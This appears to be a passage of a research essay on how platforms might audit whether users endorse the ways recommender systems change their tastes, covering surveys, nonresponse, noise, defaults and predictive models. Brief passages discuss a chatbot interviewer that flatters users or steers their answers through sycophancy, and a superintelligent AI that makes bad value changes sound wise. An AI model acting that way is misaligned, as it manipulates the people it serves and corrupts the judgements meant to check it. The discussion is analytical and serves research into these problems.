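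Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values cards are hard to manipulate because people find it difficult to describe a way of choosing that they have never practised. As evidence, they report that participants who began with ideological statements felt as well represented by their cards as other participants did. This suggests that the interview can elicit more than slogans, but it doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot had been shaping someone's way of choosing for years.

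When many people use the same system, the judges may have changed too. Suppose 90 per cent of an AI companion's users think that people become wiser when they give up demanding friendships for undemanding ones, and 40 per cent of everyone else agrees. If a tenth of the population uses the companion, 45 per cent agree overall and the graph gets no arrow. If three tenths use it, 55 per cent agree and the arrow appears. The companion would have changed the standard for judging its own effects without persuading anyone who doesn't use it.

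Researchers could detect this by counting users' and non-users' votes separately. A large gap would show that the overall majority couldn't be accepted without further scrutiny, but it wouldn't prove that the companion had misled its users, since they might have learned something from experience. The comparison would get harder as more people used the companion, and impossible once everybody did.

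Outside judges also bring back the risk of paternalism. A majority might think a man became less wise when he left a demanding career to look after his garden, and he might reasonably reply that it is none of their business. Many changes of taste may not involve wisdom at all. Few people would say that someone becomes wiser or more foolish by giving up football for antique clocks.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by several of the same researchers, argues for using richer descriptions of people's values in institutions as well as in AI systems. Klingefjord and colleagues had already suggested a more ambitious use for the graph, in which a superintelligent AI could propose new values and explain why they are wiser than existing ones, and people could check its reasoning. They are encouraged that participants accepted values that others had judged wiser than their own. But the AI would write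 the stories as well as propose the values, and if it could make a bad change sound as wise as a good one, people couldn't tell the two apart when they voted.

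## What it costs to ask

Most of these tests require people to answer questions, which takes time from users who opened a video app to watch videos. Few users answer, and those who do may not resemble the rest. Their answers might change from one day to the next, and being asked can change their opinions. A larger sample helps with only some of these problems.

### How many people a company has to ask

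Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its recommender has made users less happy with how their tastes are changing. Under the old version, 55 per cent of users whose tastes have changed endorse the change. The company wants to be able to detect a drop to 50 per cent, so it randomly assigns users to the two versions and surveys both groups.

Chance could make two equally good versions look different, or it could hide a real difference. Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of the first mistake and a 20 per cent risk of the second, which they call 80 per cent power. The number of answers the company needs in each group is then roughly

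n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two endorsement rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the two risks. With rates of 0.55 and 0.50, n is about 1,560. A slightly more exact formula gives 1,565, so about 1,570 answers in each group would be enough.

If 2 per cent of the people who see the question answer it, the company must show it to 78,500 people in each group. The 2 per cent is an assumption and may be too high. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6 per cent for a survey inside one online product, which would raise the number to about 262,000. Smaller changes take many more answers to detect. A fall from 55 to 54 per cent would require about 39,000 answers in each group, or nearly two million prompts at the 2 per cent rate.

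People who don't answer the question account for most of the time spent on it. If answering takes ten seconds and dismissing the question takes two, the 1,570 people in each group who answer spend a little over four hours in total, and the roughly 77,000 who dismiss it spend about 43 hours.

Ten seconds is also optimistic for a question about endorsement. Someone can rate a video he has just watched, but he can't judge how his tastes have changed without knowing what they were before, and perhaps what changed them. The service would have to show him this, and many people would give up before the end. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) notes that longer questionnaires got fewer replies in several analyses of postal surveys. It describes one remedy: give each person only some of the questions and predict the missing answers from the others. This works if answers to different questions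 tend to go together. It would work badly for someone with an unusual combination of views, such as a man who loves his new hobby but resents how he acquired it.

### Who answers

The people who answer may differ from the people who don't. If r is the response rate, and μᵣ and μₙ are the average answers of people who respond and people who don't, the survey differs from the truth by

(1 − r)(μₙ − μᵣ).

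Suppose 55 per cent of the people who respond to a survey endorse the change in their tastes, but only 45 per cent of the others would. At a 2 per cent response rate, true endorsement is 45.2 per cent, almost ten points lower than the survey result. Collecting ten times as many answers at the same response rate wouldn't reduce this error.

A comparison between two versions can still be sound if the error is the same in both, but a new version can change who answers. Suppose that under the old version, true endorsement is 55 per cent, and 2 per cent of users respond whether or not they endorse the change. Under the new version, true endorsement is 50 per cent, but people who endorse the change respond at 2.2 per cent and people who don't respond at 1.8 per cent. The survey would find 55 per cent endorsement both times, with the same overall response rate of 2 per cent, so the company would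 have no sign that anything was wrong.

Some evidence suggests that dissatisfied people stay silent. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used conversations from a customer service chat to predict how customers who left no rating would have rated it. Most of them were probably dissatisfied, unlike the customers who did leave ratings. This evidence is not conclusive, because the model that made the predictions had learned from the customers who responded.

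The usual correction is to give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. *USM* (2024) describes a recommender that predicts each user's chance of submitting a survey and weights the answers by the inverse of that chance. If one group responds half as often as another, each of its answers counts twice as much. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) makes a similar correction using people's age, region, activity and time on the platform.

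Weighting survey responses can correct only for differences that the company has recorded. If young men rarely respond, the company can give more weight to those who do. But if the young men who resent their new tastes are the ones who ignore the survey, the correction will amplify the views of those who are content.

### Why an audit can't judge one user's change

Even a perfect survey of this kind evaluates only the system as a whole. A result of 50 per cent could mean that half the users firmly endorse how they have changed and half firmly reject it, or that nobody has a settled view and everyone answers more or less at random. The company can't tell from the result whether to go on recommending clock films to the man who used to watch football.

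The company could look up the user's own answer, but 98 times out of 100 there won't be one. It would then have to treat the missing answer as either approval or refusal. If it assumes approval, the service may go on changing almost everyone's preferences, but if it assumes refusal, the service must leave nearly all users as they are, including the many who would have been pleased with the change.

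When the man does answer, he may not answer the same way twice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) measured how often this happens with moral judgements. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how long they had been waiting and how much they used to drink. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 choices each, with up to three days between sessions.

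Six of the choices came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and which patient appeared on the left, so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The six ranged from the easiest, where seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, to the hardest, where four facts favoured each. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, out of 1,410 who took part.

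On average, people changed their answers to the repeated choices about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They were less consistent when they found the choice difficult and when they took more of the facts into account. The way they decided also drifted. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models matched slightly less closely the further apart the sessions were.

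About half of the participants tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and fallen back on whatever mattered most to them. Or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case their later choices are the better guide. A system should ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one caused by reflection, but the choices would look the same. Other participants kept changing how much weight they gave to each fact. They might have been careless or still undecided. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons too.

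The percentages may not hold for endorsement, because the study used hypothetical decisions about strangers, lasted days rather than months, and involved no attempt to influence the participants. People might be more consistent about their own hobbies, or less consistent if they have never thought about them. But the study is a reason for caution when comparing one answer before a change with one after it. Someone who gives their usual answer 80 per cent of the time, with the exceptions falling at random, will contradict themselves on about 32 per cent of pairs of identical questions. A service that treated every such contradiction as a change of mind would often be wrong.

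Repeating a question within one sitting can help measure the noise in a person's answers, because few people's values change in that time. If the man contradicts himself as often within a sitting as between sittings a month apart, the differences over the month are probably mostly noise. But this means asking him more questions.

Noise is easier to deal with in an audit because random errors partly cancel out, but they also make real differences look smaller. If a tenth of answers are reversed, true rates of 55 and 50 per cent appear as 54 and 50. The company then needs about 2,450 answers in each group, instead of 1,570, to detect the difference.

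### When the question forms the opinion

People are inconsistent partly because they may have no opinion until someone asks for one. Psychologists who study constructed preference hold that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments on gambling that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began publishing in 1971. One bet offered a good chance of a modest prize, and another a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that people focus more on the size of the prize when naming a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing. If they had a fixed ranking of the two bets, both methods should have revealed it. From research like this, Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking for a preference is an intervention in how it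 forms.

A service might ask the man, "Are you glad you discovered antique clocks?" He has never considered this, but the question reminds him of a pleasant evening watching a film about a French carriage clock, so he says yes. If the service had asked, "Do you miss following football?", he might have thought of his friends' conversations about matches he hadn't seen, and given an answer that sounded like regret. He may remember whichever answer he gave and come to think of himself as someone who loves clocks or someone who has lost touch with football.

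His answer still has some value, because he has now thought about the matter for the first time, and a view he forms by thinking carefully could be a good one to follow. But the company chooses the wording and has an interest in the result. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop where staff from seven large platforms compared their experience with surveys. They found large differences between similar questions, such as whether a post makes the user angry and whether it would make people angry. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change.

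A company can measure some of this. It could give random groups of users different wordings of the question and see how much the answers differ. It could also leave some users unasked and check months later whether they watch different things from the users it asked.

### What the answers can buy

But there is evidence that recommenders serve people better, at least by their own account, if they use what people say they want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They trained one model on the answers to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. Then they gave each of 6,488 new participants one recommended article, chosen by one of the models or at random.

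The two models would have recommended different articles to 2,504 of the participants assigned to one of the models. The table compares the results for these participants. All rows except the first and last show averages on a seven-point scale.

| | Article chosen for actual preferences | Article chosen for ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
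| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People were less keen to read what they ideally wanted and enjoyed it less, but they thought more highly of it and of the service. A company that measured only clicks would choose the other model. But the extra money is hypothetical, and a business that sells advertising can be more certain of losing clicks.

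The study measured people's feelings about a single article just after they had read it. Their tastes had no time to change, so the study can't show whether people would endorse how a year of such recommendations had changed them. Each participant also had to move two sliders for each of 42 articles before the models could make a prediction, which is a lot of work for one recommendation. A real service would probably use clicks and saved articles instead.

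Asking people what they want can also have effects they didn't ask for. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 users of Twitter, now X. They collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm had picked for each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked each user about every tweet in their set, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

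Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18. The researchers then built a feed for each user from the ten tweets that user most wanted to see. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, and contained less hostility between political groups.

Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The feed contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about the same amount towards the other side. Someone could fully endorse such a feed while it made them more one-sided. The result may depend on the researchers having only about twenty tweets per user to choose from. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility without showing people more from their own side.

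### What platforms do with surveys

Large platforms already survey their users, mostly about single posts or videos. Of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop, five said they used such surveys to train models that predict how other users would answer. Surveys about the platform as a whole were less useful, because participants agreed that most ranking changes had too small an effect on overall satisfaction to measure reliably. Effects on broad outcomes such as well-being and political polarisation were typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 answers in each group.

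This makes endorsement harder to audit, because asking a user whether he approves of how he has changed over a year is more like asking about his life than about a video. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on such things, since experiments that last a few months and measure individual users can miss a lot.

Companies also choose their questions by what they need to know. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions about a video on a large social media platform. The first asked how likely users were to come back for more posts like it, the second how well it matched their interests, and the third whether it was worth their time. They collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. Answers to the first question raised the accuracy of predictions about next-day return from 78 to 83 per cent. Answers to the other two made no significant difference.

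The researchers present this as a way to serve users' long-term interests. When they used predicted answers in ranking, users reported bad content and clicked "not interested" less often. But people can expect to return to a service they wish they used less. The question "Was this worth your time?" comes closer to measuring endorsement, but a company that picks questions by how well they predict return visits will tend to drop it.

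Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that does ask about interests. The company asks randomly chosen users of Facebook's short-video feed a single question, how well a video matches their interests, and trains a model to predict the answers. According to Meta's own figures, ranking with the model increased high ratings by 5.4 per cent and reduced low ratings by 6.84 per cent in a test with over 10 million users.

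For preference change, such a result is ambiguous. Ratings go up if the videos fit people's interests better, but also if people's interests move towards the videos. The survey measures only how well the two match, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Asking only about large or sudden changes

A company can ask users fewer questions by asking only when something important seems to have happened. Under Ashton and Franklin's consent proposal, someone who watches 200 short videos a day could spend more than half an hour a day answering questions, assuming one ten-second question per video. If the company asked only when that person's tastes had shifted a lot within a month, they might see one question a year.

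If 3 per cent of a million users have such a shift in a given month, the service asks 30,000 people instead of a million. But to measure the shift, it relies on a model that infers tastes from behaviour, and the model may take cartoons watched by a visiting nephew as the user's own new interest. The service doesn't need a drift forecast, because it compares each user with their own past.

A rule like this misses slow changes. If it triggers when a user's share of evenings spent on one subject moves by ten percentage points in a month, a steady rise of six points a month will never trigger it, though it adds up to 72 points in a year. The service can catch this by also comparing the user's current share with the share a year earlier. No rule of this kind will catch a user who wanted to change but couldn't because the feed kept showing him the same things.

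Prompting only people who changed abruptly also weakens the audit. At a 2 per cent response rate, 30,000 prompts produce 600 answers, far fewer than the 1,570 the company needs in each group, and these people's views may differ from everyone else's.

### Settings that stay in place

A service could ask once and keep the answer, for instance through a setting such as "Don't try to interest me in gambling." This takes the user almost no effort after the first day, but most people never use such settings. On most of the platforms in the workshop, no more than a few per cent of users used any control other than following accounts.

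The default can matter more than the user's opinion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn it on, 0.72 per cent did. When it was on by default, 35 per cent left it on. If the two groups were similar, about a third of users would have kept whichever default they were given. For those people, the setting reflects the company's choice and is not evidence of their endorsement.

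Prompting people to use a control helps, and one platform said it could increase use by as much as ten times. But it brings back some of the burden that the setting was supposed to avoid. Settings also go out of date. A woman who asked for no parenting videos at twenty-five may have forgotten the setting by the time she has a baby at thirty-two. An expiry date would make the service ask her again, though by then the service may have influenced her answer.

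### Letting a language model do the interviewing

A chatbot could ask users about their tastes in conversation. This would save the cost of human interviewers and let people answer in their own words, including about things a form's designer hadn't thought of. Some participants at the workshop thought an AI assistant might get more people to say what they want from a feed, but they called this speculative and pointed out that people who won't press a button may not write full sentences either.

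Having a chatbot interview users saves the company more time than it saves the users. The interviews in moral graph elicitation took about 15 minutes each. At that length, 1,570 interviews would take users nearly 400 hours in total. The people willing to do one also probably like talking to chatbots more than most people do.

If people often form their opinions while answering, an interviewer who picks the follow-up questions and sums up the replies also has many chances to shape those opinions. The man says he quite likes the clock films but sometimes feels he has wasted an evening. A summary that calls him "someone who values quiet, absorbing interests" is fair and flattering but leaves out his doubts, and he may well accept it. A chatbot that tends to agree with people, as in the experiments on sycophancy, could make him surer of whatever he said first.

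The risk is greatest when a company's chatbot asks users about the effects of that company's service. An outside organisation could run the interviews instead. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the interviewer would still influence the answers. To measure this influence, researchers could randomly assign people to one of two interviewers, one that asks first about what they have gained and one that asks first about what they have lost. If 60 per cent endorse the change in one group and 45 per cent in the other, the order of the questions accounts for the 15-point difference.

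### Predicting endorsement

The cheapest method is for the company to survey only a sample of users, train a model to predict whether a user would endorse a given change, and use the predictions for everyone. It can then have a prediction for every user and every possible recommendation, including for the 98 per cent of users who never answer surveys.

This replaces the drift forecast with a forecast of what the man would say about what he has come to like. The company can check this forecast against real answers, which it can't do with a prediction of his idealised judgement. But the forecasting model is trained on the people who respond, so if they differ from those who don't, its predictions will be skewed toward them.

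Predictions about individual users are also weak. One platform at the workshop said that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' answers. If half of all users endorse a change and the model predicts that half will, a correlation of 0.2 means the model is right for 60 per cent of users, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Khambatta and colleagues' model of ideal preferences was off by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale.

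Newer models may do better. Meta reports that when its older rules identified a video as a true interest, users agreed 48.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for its new model. Bakhshi and colleagues set their model's confidence thresholds so that about 80 per cent of promotions and 60 per cent of demotions are correct. About two in five demotions are therefore mistakes, even after excluding users who gave neutral answers.

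Such mistakes do little harm when they concern one video. If the service demotes a video that the man would have liked, he watches another. A mistake about how he would judge a year's change in his tastes is more serious, and he can't correct it if he doesn't know that the service made a prediction.

The errors get worse if a system optimizes for the predictions. A recommender that searches thousands of possible ways to change a user for the one with the highest predicted endorsement will tend to find changes that the predictor overrates. If the predictor was trained on answers that people gave after changing, it will also rate highly the changes that themselves lead people to approve of them, so the circularity problem extends to people who were never asked.

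A company can check the predictor by continuing to survey a small random sample of users, without training on their answers. If the model predicts that 70 per cent of users endorse their new tastes, but only 55 per cent of 400 randomly chosen respondents do, the difference is far too large to be chance. At a 2 per cent response rate, this check takes 20,000 prompts. Asking only the users for whom the model's predictions are uncertain would take fewer prompts, but it would miss the cases where the predictions are confident and wrong.
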